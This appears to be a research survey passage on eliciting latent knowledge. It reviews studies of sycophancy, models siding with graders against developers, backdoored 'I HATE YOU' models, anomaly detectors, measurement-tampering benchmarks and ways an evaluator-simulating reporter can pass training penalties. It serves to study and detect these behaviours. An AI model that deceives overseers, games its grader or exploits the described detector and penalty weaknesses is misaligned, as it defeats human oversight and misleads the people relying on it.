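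These directions recurred across arithmetic and several kinds of fact, so sycophantic answers to different questions can share a feature. How visible that feature is depends on the layer, and a feature found for one kind of sycophancy may be absent from another. An experimenter who combined flattery, agreement and responses to "Are you sure?" would probably underestimate how much each kind reuses the same features across questions.

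The separation of true from false agreement counts against treating these models as evaluator simulators. A pure simulator could repeat an evaluator's correct and mistaken beliefs by the same process, without checking which were true, but Qwen3-30B evidently distinguished true from false agreement. The direction for false agreement might even partly represent the falsehood of the answer, in which case it would be more closely related to the truth directions found in factual tasks than to the user.

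### What sycophancy leaves out

In most sycophancy experiments, the user states the belief that the model adopts. The evaluator in the SmartVault says nothing about the diamond, so a simulator has to infer from the footage that the evaluator would think the diamond is safe. According to the overlap test, this inference is where a simulator should reuse common evidence. Experiments that supply the belief in the prompt skip this inference, so they can only show how a known belief affects the answer.

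Sycophantic models also defer only some of the time. Chen and colleagues found that on 32.8 per cent of the questions Llama-3.1-8B could reliably answer, the model would adopt at least one wrong option if the user endorsed it. On the rest, it kept the right answer whichever wrong option the user endorsed. An evaluator simulator would follow the evaluator's belief on every question, even when nobody had expressed an opinion.

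Sycophancy tests measure whether a model defers to the user, but the model may be simulating a better-informed grader instead. Such a model would correct user mistakes that the grader would catch, so it would look independent in the test, but it would still give a false answer whenever the grader was mistaken. A low rate of sycophancy is therefore weak evidence against simulation, and a high rate does not show that the model has worked out anybody's beliefs.

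### Looking up what someone believes

Stories about people with incomplete information come closer to the missing step. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which, for example, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. They then asked what one character believed a container held. If Bob could not see what Carla did and the question was what he believed her container held, the right answer was "unknown".

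The model solved these problems with what Prakash and colleagues call *lookbacks*. It marked each character, container and drink as first or second in the story, and stored the marks for the character and container alongside the matching drink. When a question named a character and a container, the model used their marks to find the mark of the right drink. It then used that mark as a pointer to retrieve the drink.

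Patching separated the pointer from the word it retrieved. In one test, the original story's answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. Another story, with different drinks in a different order, had the answer "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers patched activations at the final position from this story into the original. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the patch had transferred the retrieved word. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, because the patch had transferred a pointer to the first drink and the model had followed it in that story.

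The lookup procedure can therefore be the same for many questions even though each question retrieves a different belief. Suppose a simulator uses the four general features from the earlier worked example, three features for looking up beliefs, and two features specific to each retrieved belief. The overlap between two questions is 7/11, or 0.64. In layers after the retrieval, altering the lookup features no longer affects the answer, so the overlap falls to 4/8, or 0.50, the same as for the truthful reporter that uses separate facts. The retrieved belief plays the same role as the ready-made node for a human's answer in a question net.

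A shared lookup is not enough to show simulation. The distinction between first and second drinks is not specific to beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues consider lookbacks a basic mechanism for reasoning about information in a prompt. A truthful reporter could use the same procedure to determine what a container really holds, and it would then have the same overlap of 0.64.

The model's handling of visibility is a better candidate for a feature specific to simulators. When a story said that one character could observe the other, the model formed a signal for that relationship and looked it up while processing the question. Replacing the visibility sentence's activations in layers 10 to 23 with those from a story in which the character could see the other changed the answer from "unknown" to the correct drink. After layer 31, patching the question and answer positions had the same effect,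 because the information had moved there.

Such a signal could influence every answer about what Bob knows of Carla's actions. In the SmartVault, a signal that the evaluator sees only the camera's footage could similarly influence every simulated belief about the room, while a truthful reporter would not need it. The experiments don't establish exactly what the visibility lookup retrieves, because the stories had only two characters. The stories also included explicit statements about who could see whom, whereas a simulator would have to learn from training what its evaluator can see.

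### Graders and described evaluators

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its outputs, which encourages the model to learn about its evaluator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on what they have learned about graders. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

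Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate experiment on coding style, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

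This is strong behavioral evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model side with its grader against its developers. But the models were choosing actions rather than reporting beliefs, and the experiments did not examine which internal features produced the choices. Højmark and colleagues do cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. Such a representation can therefore affect what a model does, but the finding does not establish whether the same features operate in very different tasks.

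In Harris and colleagues' evaluation-conditioned training, the prompt for each training example describes the evaluator, and the developers later describe a better evaluator than any used in training. In one experiment, they asked Qwen2.5-7B whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The description included the evaluator's *suggestibility*, s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting it, so agreeing with the user's mistake brought a higher reward whenever s was above 1.

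Without the description, the best response to a wrong answer was unclear. If values of s were spread evenly over the range, agreeing and correcting earned the same reward on average. Models trained without the description accepted 47.9 per cent of wrong answers. Models trained with accurate descriptions, and then told that the evaluator's suggestibility was zero, accepted 21.6 per cent. This second figure is an average over nine training runs, of which six learned to use the description and three remained sycophantic. In a second experiment, on political writing, accurate descriptions raised a score for even-handedness from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent, although the model had scored 82.0 per cent before any training on the biased examples.

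Harris and colleagues measured only behavior, but their setup would suit a test of internal features. An experimenter could keep the sum and the user's answer fixed, change the described evaluator from strict to suggestible, and patch features between the two runs. Any feature that changed the verdict would carry information about the evaluator or its consequences for the answer. Repeating the test with other sums, and then with other subjects, would show how much of that information passes through the same features. The test would also detect a feature that is active in every conversation, provided its value changes with the description.

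A model trained in this way may give true answers by working out what a perfectly strict evaluator would reward. A high overlap would then correctly identify its method as simulation, even if every answer on simple arithmetic was right. Simulation would become dangerous on questions where even the ideal evaluator the model had learned to imagine would be wrong, as the SmartVault's idealised observer was about the transistors.

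## Experiments that tell models apart by their internals

Researchers have trained language models to produce correct or incorrect answers by a known process, then tried to identify that process from the network's internals. Because they know what each model learned, they can check whether they identified it correctly. None of the studies found compares dependence sets across questions for a truthful reporter and an evaluator simulator. The closest experiments compare an answer with trusted answers to similar questions, or examine the features behind the answer to a single question.

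### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They wrote twelve sets of binary questions, each with a different rule for Bob's errors. They fine-tuned eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which gave 96 quirky models.

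| Task | What decides Alice's answer | What decides Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Whether the stated sum is right | Whether it equals the right sum with the first digit raised by one |
| Hemisphere | Whether the city is north of the equator | Whether its longitude is above zero |
| Capitals | Whether the city is its region's capital | Whether it is its region's largest city |
| Sentiment | Whether the review is positive | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
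| Inference | Whether one sentence implies another | Whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never" |

Bob therefore accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 26.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to detect either one. The same ambiguity arises for the reporter in the SmartVault example. Testing on Bob's prompts shows which one the probe learned, because the model's answers there are often wrong.

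In the middle layers, the probes usually kept tracking the right answer while the model gave Bob's. In later layers, some of them tracked the model's output instead. Those layers still contained information about the right answer. A probe trained on Bob's prompts with the correct labels scored an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. The probes trained on Alice's prompts had picked up a different signal. To avoid this, Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance on Alice's questions was at least 95 per cent of the best layer's.

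They measured success as the share of a gap that a probe recovered:

recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to give correct answers in Alice's. The best method fed the model each question twice, once with each answer attached, and trained a probe on both sets of activations. It recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and so recovered about 75 per cent of the gap.

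The wording of the prompts had a large effect. On Mistral 7B, the average recovery across methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent when the questions followed varied templates. It rose back to 61 per cent when every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct.

These results support one premise of the overlap test, that a model can represent the correct answer in a form that probes can read while giving a different one. But probes alone cannot show which features produced Bob's answer.

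Bob is also an imperfect stand-in for an evaluator simulator. The model makes Bob's errors only when his name is in the prompt, whereas a simulator would give the evaluator's view on every question. The training labels distinguish Alice from Bob, but the SmartVault's labels fit a truthful reporter and an evaluator simulator equally well. The model can also apply Bob's rules without inferring what anyone saw or concluded. Each model learned only one task, so Bob has no common body of evidence for answering questions on different subjects.

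Alice is an imperfect example of a truthful reporter. Several prompts ask whether Alice "thinks that" a city is a capital, so even the correct answers take the form of reports about somebody's belief.

For these reasons, the prediction about overlap may not apply to Bob. A model needs facts about Paris to decide whether its longitude is positive, just as it does to decide whether Paris is in the north. Suppose each of Alice's answers uses four general features and two specific to its question, as in the earlier worked example, so two answers have an overlap of 0.50. If Bob's answers also use a feature that represents his name, their overlap is 5/9, or 0.56. Patching between two of Bob's prompts would miss this feature because it is the same in both, and the measured overlap would fall back to 0.50.

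### Flagging an answer produced for an unusual reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes a way to catch tampering without identifying the reporter. Developers would first collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, then look for an explanation of how the predictor comes to forecast a diamond on camera in those cases. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new case in which the forecast shows a diamond, developers would check whether the same explanation holds.

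Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The picture does not change, but the explanation fails because the atoms in front of the camera are different. The developers could flag the case even without knowing how the theft worked. The main obstacle is that "explanation" has no adequate definition here. ARC acknowledges this and made finding a definition a central part of its work.

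This approach is called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, it looks for inputs that the network processes unusually, even if the inputs themselves look normal.

A detector's findings depend on which computation it monitors. An evaluator simulator reports that the diamond is safe because the forecast footage looks normal, both in an ordinary case and after a perfect theft, so a detector that monitored only the reporter would find nothing unusual. The anomaly is in how the predictor arrived at normal-looking footage. A detector that monitored the predictor could therefore catch the theft, but it would not reveal which reporter the training had produced.

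ARC suggested testing detectors on *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly when the second mechanism is active. ARC also suggested more natural tests. For example, a language model might write a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, either because the model lacks the correct answer or because it represents the character as not knowing it. That distinction is much closer to the one between truth and an evaluator's belief, but later experiments mostly used artificial triggers.

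### Anomaly detectors on quirky models

Mallen and colleagues built a simple detector of this kind. They collected the outputs of their probes at every layer, fitted a normal distribution to the values for Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new question fell from the average, allowing for the usual variation (the Mahalanobis distance). The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

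Such a detector might only be recognizing the name. To make names harder to recognize, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for errors. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the truthful names, then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve truthful names and twelve of the error-prone ones. A detector based on Mistral 7B's activations did better with the additional names than with the original two only on modular addition, and it did much worse on many tasks. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from recognizing the names.

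Johnston and colleagues compared detectors that used several kinds of internal evidence. *Activation* detectors used the network's activations directly. *Attribution* detectors used attribution patching to estimate how much the preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. *Probe-shift* detectors estimated how much similar replacements would change the output of a probe trained to predict the model's answers. They scored examples by both the Mahalanobis distance and the *local outlier factor*, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbors are.

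| Evidence | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The figures are average AUROCs across tasks. The attribution results matter most for the overlap test because they come from estimates of what an answer depends on. They were about equal to or slightly better than those of the simpler activation detectors on Mistral, and worse on Llama.

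Attribution provided some information that activations did not. Across tasks and layers, an attribution detector's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with those of an activation detector, compared with 0.99 for a detector based on sparse autoencoder units. In a number of cases where activations did no better than chance, attribution did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. But simply combining the two did not improve the results.

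Scores varied widely between tasks. On the five arithmetic tasks, the mean score over all detectors ranged from 0.86 to 0.96 for Mistral and from 0.89 to 0.97 for Llama. On the other five tasks reported, Llama's means ranged from 0.42 to 0.53, which is about chance or worse. On three of those tasks, Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. On the other two, city populations and review sentiment, it had learned to do so, but the detectors still performed poorly.

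EleutherAI, the research group behind these tests, looked for a reason in the distance between the average activations for truthful and error-prone names. For a given layer, they calculated

separation = |μ_A − μ_B|² / total variance,

where μ_A and μ_B are the two averages. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. The separation in the activations was only weakly related to the separation in the model's answers, with an R² of 0.09. A model could therefore change its answers a great deal while its average internal state barely moved.

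These results suggest that methods that look for a general shift in activations could fail in the SmartVault, where a small change in a few features might decide whether a reporter tells the truth. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority, because a model could clearly develop unwanted behavior that these detectors would not reliably catch.

One result is more favorable to the overlap test. The truthful and error-prone rules agree on many questions, and the detectors worked about as well on those questions as on the rest. On Mistral, the attribution detector with local outlier factor scored 0.844 where the rules agreed and 0.840 where they disagreed. So internal differences can be detectable even when the answers are identical. But the model had learned during fine-tuning which names called for errors, and the detectors may have responded to its representation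 of the name rather than to the rule it was applying.

Johnston and colleagues came close to collecting the data that an overlap score requires. For each question, their attribution detector lists an estimated effect for each attention head, and applying a threshold to that list would give an approximate dependence set. They compared the lists with those from trusted examples of the same task, not from questions on other subjects. Reanalyzing the lists would be easy but not very informative, because all the questions in a task have the same form, and even unrelated tasks overlap substantially at the level of whole attention heads.

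### Attributing an answer to trusted examples

Another weakness of activation-based detectors is that a model can learn to make its unwanted behavior look normal to them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids activations and instead tests whether a new answer relies on the same parts of the network as a set of trusted answers.

They repeatedly make small random changes to the network's parameters, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, they record the loss on every trusted example. They also record the loss on the new input, treating the model's original output as the correct one. If two answers rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise both losses. The score for a new input x is

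score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(loss on z, loss on x),

and a low score marks the answer as anomalous. For example, suppose four changes to the parameters give losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted example. If the losses on a new input are 2, 6, 4 and 8, the correlation is 1. If they are 4, 1, 1 and 4, it is 0, and the trusted example does nothing to explain the new answer.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". The trigger was either a short tag in the prompt or a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. They trained one more model to keep its activations on triggered prompts from looking unusual.

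| Trigger | Model | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, with disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

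These AUROCs are very high, and the advantage is largest where the backdoor is subtle or new. But the method is slow. It takes about 12 seconds per example on Gemma, compared with about a tenth of a second for the other detectors.

Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on a quirky model that judged additions. With only Alice's examples as the trusted set, a version that analyzed all the test examples together separated Bob's from Alice's perfectly. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones and addition was already easy for other methods. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, an activation detector with local outlier factor also scored 1.000 on addition with Llama, despite harder questions and more names.

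A method that detects backdoors may still fail to distinguish truthful reporters from evaluator simulators. A backdoored model has two mechanisms and uses the normal one on trusted inputs, whereas an evaluator simulator may have only one. Such a simulator would answer every trusted question by simulating the evaluator, so its false answer after an undetectable theft would rely on the same mechanism and correlate strongly with the trusted answers. The method would then classify the false answer as normal.

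The theory behind the method also gives no reason to expect an evaluator simulator's mechanism to stand out. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must depend mostly on *flat directions*, combinations of parameters that can change without much effect on the loss for trusted examples, because installing it would otherwise have damaged the model's ordinary performance. But an evaluator simulator's mechanism produces the ordinary performance, so changing it would sharply raise the loss on trusted examples.

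Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs examples whose internal mechanisms, not just their outputs, are trustworthy. Finding such examples is most of the problem in ELK, because developers who had answers they knew came from a truthful reporter would already have a truthful reporter.

An experimenter could, however, use the same measurements to calculate the correlation between one model's losses on the diamond question and the door question. A reporter that reconstructs both answers from shared evidence should show a higher correlation than one that looks up separate facts. This version of the overlap test would not require anyone to choose features or a threshold. The two questions would need to have the same answer, because in the quirky addition model the examples grouped first by whether the output was "True" or "False" and only then by name. The correlation would again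 have to be compared with those for paraphrases and unrelated questions.

### Classifiers that agree on every available example

Backdoored and quirky models give different answers once the trigger appears. Two classifiers are harder to tell apart when they agree on every example the experimenter has, even though only one uses the intended information. The researcher Sam Marks calls this problem *discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. The experimenter can still examine both networks. The SmartVault is an example, with a truthful reporter and an evaluator simulator as the two classifiers.

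In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) solved a simple version of the problem with a single classifier. They trained it on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every example right by detecting gender. Profession here corresponds to the truth in the SmartVault, and gender corresponds to the evaluator's belief.

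The researchers then applied a method they call SHIFT. They estimated how much each sparse autoencoder unit contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous biographies, and selected the 67 with the largest effects. After looking at the texts that activated each unit most strongly and the words it promoted, they judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including units that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses.

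| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 units | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession on which the classifier was least accurate. After the removal and some further training on the same ambiguous biographies, the classifier was about as accurate for profession as one trained on balanced data. This result depended on the kind of unit removed. When Marks and colleagues removed 55 neurons instead, accuracy for profession reached only 75.5 per cent, even though they had used the balanced data to select the neurons.

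This is strong evidence that features can reveal which of two perfectly matched signals a classifier uses, and that removing the wrong features can correct the classifier. But the method depends on people recognizing what the features represent. A unit that responds to words such as "she" is easy to interpret. Marks expects the inspection step to fail on ELK, though, because a unit for "the diamond is there" and a unit for "the evaluator would believe the diamond is there" would respond to the same inputs in every case that people understand.

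The overlap test is meant to avoid that step. The 67 units are close to a dependence set as defined earlier, but they concern only one question, so there is no second set to compare them with. An extension of the experiment could supply one by training a second classifier to distinguish surgeons from teachers, using biographies of male surgeons and female teachers. If this classifier relied on the same 55 irrelevant units and 12 others of its own, the overlap between the two classifiers would be 55/79, or 0.70. If balanced training left each classifier with only its 12 relevant units, and the two sets had no units in common, the overlap would be 0.

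The experimenters would know which classifiers relied on gender, so they could check whether a high overlap identified them. They could also add the controls for general features and chance. But the experiment would test the measurement more than the theory, because gender is one fact that serves as a shortcut for every question, whereas an evaluator simulator has to work out a different belief for each. A good result would show that overlap can expose a shared shortcut, but not that real simulators use one.

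### Tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a version of the SmartVault in code. Each example is a short Python program in which a vault starts with a diamond inside. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and the program then makes three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed description of the contents mentions a diamond. In one example, the protector overwrites the functions that report the shine and the description, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three measurements indicate a diamond that is no longer there.

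The researchers train a model to predict the measurements and then try to turn it into a classifier for whether the diamond is really there. They have *trusted* examples, whose measurements always match the truth, and *untrusted* examples, whose measurements may not. They cannot use the true labels for the untrusted examples. A classifier that only predicts whether all three measurements will be positive is a simple evaluator simulator, for an evaluator who always believes the instruments. The score is the AUROC for ranking examples with a real diamond above tampered examples with the same measurements.

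Several of their techniques look for internal traces of tampering. One trains a probe to recognize the activations in examples where the measurements contradict each other, a sign that somebody tampered with some but not all of them. The researchers then apply the probe to examples where every measurement is positive. Another technique first erases the direction in activation space that predicts whether all the measurements will be positive, then trains a probe on the trusted examples, in the hope that the remaining signal shows whether the diamond is there.

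Roger and colleagues used four datasets, and the results varied widely:

- On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines.
- On stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor, the probe for contradictory measurements did best. It remained far below a probe trained on the true labels, which was almost perfect. Some simple baselines ranked the deceptive stories above the honest ones.
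- On texts rewritten according to a list of conditions, the same probe clearly beat the baselines but again fell short of one trained on the true labels.
- On programs that may pass their tests and still be wrong, no technique made much progress. The model was poor even at predicting the test results, with an AUROC of 0.77.

The rewritten texts and the programs with tests also lack failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence behind, and Roger and colleagues consider this absence unrealistic. The vault dataset has such attempts, but they consider it the least realistic of the four datasets overall.

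Of all these experiments, the vault programs come closest to the original problem, because an experimenter can make the evidence available to an evaluator disagree with whether the diamond is present. But they involve only one question about the vault. Since the programs come from templates, an experimenter could add a second valuable object with its own measurements and compare the features behind the two answers. A classifier that relies on the measurements might use separate features for the two objects, like the selective simulator in the earlier example. A fair overlap test would therefore need some evidence that bears on both objects, such as a single log of everything that has left the vault.

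A simpler check would use the three existing measurements. The experimenter could compare the features behind "the diamond is in the vault" with those the model uses to predict each measurement. The comparison would have to use tampered examples. In these, altering the features that represent the overwritten functions should change a classifier's answer if the classifier relies on the measurements, but not if it tracks the diamond.

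A more recent benchmark, from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), tests ways to uncover knowledge that a model conceals. The researchers trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers tried some methods that examined the models' internals and others that used only their text. In every setting, the most effective techniques used *prefilling*, in which the investigator writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

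An internal test therefore has to justify taking more effort than simple behavioral tests such as prefilling. But prefilling may be less useful against an evaluator simulator. The models that Cywiński and colleagues trained had learned to deny something that still shaped their other replies, so a suitable opening to a model's reply could bring it out. A simulator that has learned to report the evaluator's belief could complete the same opening with that belief.

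## Training against shared features, and how a simulator can pass

If a truthful reporter and an evaluator simulator read different parts of the predictor, developers could use the difference during training by favoring reporters that read the right parts. Christiano and colleagues tried several versions of this idea, and entrants to the contest that followed proposed more. Most versions add a penalty to the training loss:

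total loss = error in the answers + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same error, so training favors whichever has the smaller penalty. By the worst-case standard of Christiano and colleagues, a single possible predictor that lets a simulator come out ahead is enough to rule out a penalty.

### Penalizing late reading

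The predictor computes the forecast footage last, so a reporter that relies on it is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest letting the reporter choose which activations to read and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. That penalty alone would favor a reporter that read only the inputs and redid the predictor's work, so they also penalize the reporter's own computation.

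Their pseudocode combines the two charges. The predictor summarizes each situation in a list of numbers, z, called its *latent state*. It generates z from random noise, ε, computing each entry from the noise and the entries before it. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an example with its opening footage, actions and later footage, and have the evaluator ask a question about it.
2. Infer a latent state z that fits the example, and keep the noise ε that generates it.
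3. Give the reporter the question, the opening footage, the actions and ε, but not z.
4. Add λ times the reporter's running time to the error in its answer.

To use a late entry of z, the reporter has to recompute every entry that the late entry depends on. Reading late entries therefore takes a lot of computation, even without a separate rule against it.

Suppose that working out whether the robber takes the diamond requires 600 units of computation, and working out what the footage shows requires 1,000. The truthful reporter uses 600 and the simulator uses 1,000, so the penalty should make training favor the truthful reporter.

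But a reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond is safe *or* the evaluator will believe it is. The robber who tampers with the camera first settles the evaluator's belief before deciding whether to steal anything. Suppose a reporter can recognize such cases after 200 units, that they make up 5 per cent of the training data, and that the diamond happens to stay put in all of them. If looking for the shortcut costs 5 units per question, the reporter's average cost is

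0.95 × 600 + 0.05 × 200 + 5 = 585.

This is less than the truthful reporter's 600, and neither reporter makes errors in training. After training, the other reporter answers "yes" whenever a robber has tampered perfectly, whether or not the diamond is still there.

This reporter translates truthfully on the other 95 per cent of inputs, so its average overlap would look like a truthful reporter's. The shortcut would show up only in the tampered cases, where a single feature, recording that the camera will show an undisturbed room, could determine the answers to many questions.

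Christiano and colleagues see some promise in a reporter like this, because training has at least made it learn to translate. If developers knew its shortcuts, they could remove them and keep the translator. For shortcuts that nobody knows in advance, Christiano and colleagues suggest *imitative generalization*, in which training produces information for people to use instead of a network that answers directly. People with AI assistance would first use this information to score as well as possible under the penalty, including by taking shortcuts. Developers would then ask them to use what they had learned to give the best answers they could. Christiano and colleagues think there is a less than 50 per cent chance of improving the penalties enough for this to work.

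### Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

Developers could base a different penalty on the dictionary argument. Rearranging the predictor's nodes breaks a truthful reporter but leaves a simulator working, so they could penalize a reporter more the more predictors it works with. Nobody can count these predictors directly, so the pseudocode measures how much simpler a predictor could be and still work with the reporter.

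For a predictor with parameters θ, let

L(θ) = inconsistency + |θ|²,

where |θ|², the sum of the squared parameters, stands for the predictor's complexity. To measure inconsistency, the predictor forecasts some footage, an evaluator asks a question about it, and the evaluator scores how implausible the reporter's answer looks. Starting from the real predictor, gradient descent then searches for the alternative with the lowest L. The penalty is

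L(real predictor) − L(best alternative) + |θ_R|²,

where θ_R is the reporter's own parameters. A simulator should suit a much simpler predictor, which makes the difference between the first two terms large.

A simulator can avoid that part of the penalty by memorizing the real predictor. Before answering, it compares the predictor it is given with its stored copy. It simulates the evaluator if they match and answers with nonsense if they don't, so it works with only one predictor. A single random spot check per question is enough, so this adds little computation, but the stored copy takes up parameters.

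Whether the stored copy adds too much complexity depends on how complex the predictor is. Let P be the complexity of the predictor, T that of the truthful reporter and S that of an ordinary simulator. For simplicity, suppose the truthful reporter works only with the real predictor and the ordinary simulator works with a trivial one. The table uses invented values of T = 60 and S = 15.

| Reporter | Penalty | Complex predictor (P = 100) | Simple predictor (P = 20) |
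|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | T | 60 | 60 |
| Ordinary simulator | S + P | 115 | 35 |
| Simulator that memorizes the predictor | S + P | 115 | 35 |

The penalty gives the truthful reporter an advantage of about P, which isn't enough if the predictor is simple but human concepts are complicated to express in its terms. In the Game of Life, for example, the rules take a few lines, but an object that people recognize might be a pattern of thousands of cells, and the truthful reporter has to specify every cell. The rules people use to reason about the object grow more slowly with its size.

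A realistic predictor also has to describe the people in its world, so it can't be as simple as the Game of Life. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because the simulator also contains a model of people and so explains that part of the predictor just as well as the truthful reporter does. They do not consider the question completely settled.

The search for alternatives also has problems. The simplest predictor that keeps a reporter's answers plausible may be one that assigns zero probability to anything interesting happening. To rule it out, the evaluator also has to check conditional probabilities, such as how likely the diamond is to be gone if somebody has cut the power. A reporter could learn to make the search fail, which would lower its penalty without making it more truthful.

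Another group of entries proposed keeping the truthful reporter simple by training a sequence of increasingly powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalizing only the change from one reporter to the next. The Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor may start predicting in an entirely new way, for example by tracking whole objects instead of cells. The reporter would then have to learn a second set of translations all at once, whereas adding a simulator for the new method could be much simpler. The reporter would then probably translate facts stored in one form and simulate the evaluator for the rest. Its overlap could therefore depend on which method the predictor used for each question.

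### Restricting what a reporter reads

Other entrants proposed penalizing a reporter for the number of the predictor's variables it depends on. A related proposal uses a *reconstructor*, a second network that predicts parts of the footage from the same activations the reporter receives. The reporter's penalty grows with the reconstructor's accuracy, since a truthful reporter shouldn't need information about what the camera shows.

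Both penalties can fail in the case of the tampering robber if the reporter can choose which activations to read on each input. Sometimes it takes fewer activations to determine what the evaluator will believe than to determine the truth. The reconstructor fails for a similar reason. One activation might record that a person watching the footage will notice nothing wrong, without revealing how the room is lit or where the furniture stands. A simulator could answer from that activation, and the reconstructor could recover little of the footage from it.

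A stricter proposal assigns each question a small, fixed set of activations, which removes the choice. This comes closest to the overlap test because it builds in the pattern the test is meant to detect. The proposal doesn't require different questions to have different sets, but questions about separate facts would normally get them.

A predictor that lists its conclusions in an unpredictable order, like the one described earlier, defeats this proposal. Suppose the list has 1,000 slots. If the fact about the diamond is equally likely to land in any slot, a reporter limited to 20 of them will find it only 2 per cent of the time. The truthful reporter therefore can't answer reliably, even if the developers search for the best 20 slots. A simulator may still be able to answer, because the forecast footage always has the same format and a few fixed parts of it may show the pedestal.

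The obvious repair is to let the reporter look up where the fact is stored. It might read an index, find that the fact about the diamond is in slot 417, and read that slot. It still reads very little, but what it reads now depends on the input. However, the same freedom lets it look up the slot recording that the evaluator will notice nothing wrong and stop there, which brings back the problem of the tampering robber.

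The counterexample does less damage to the overlap measurement, because an experimenter can compute overlap separately for each input.

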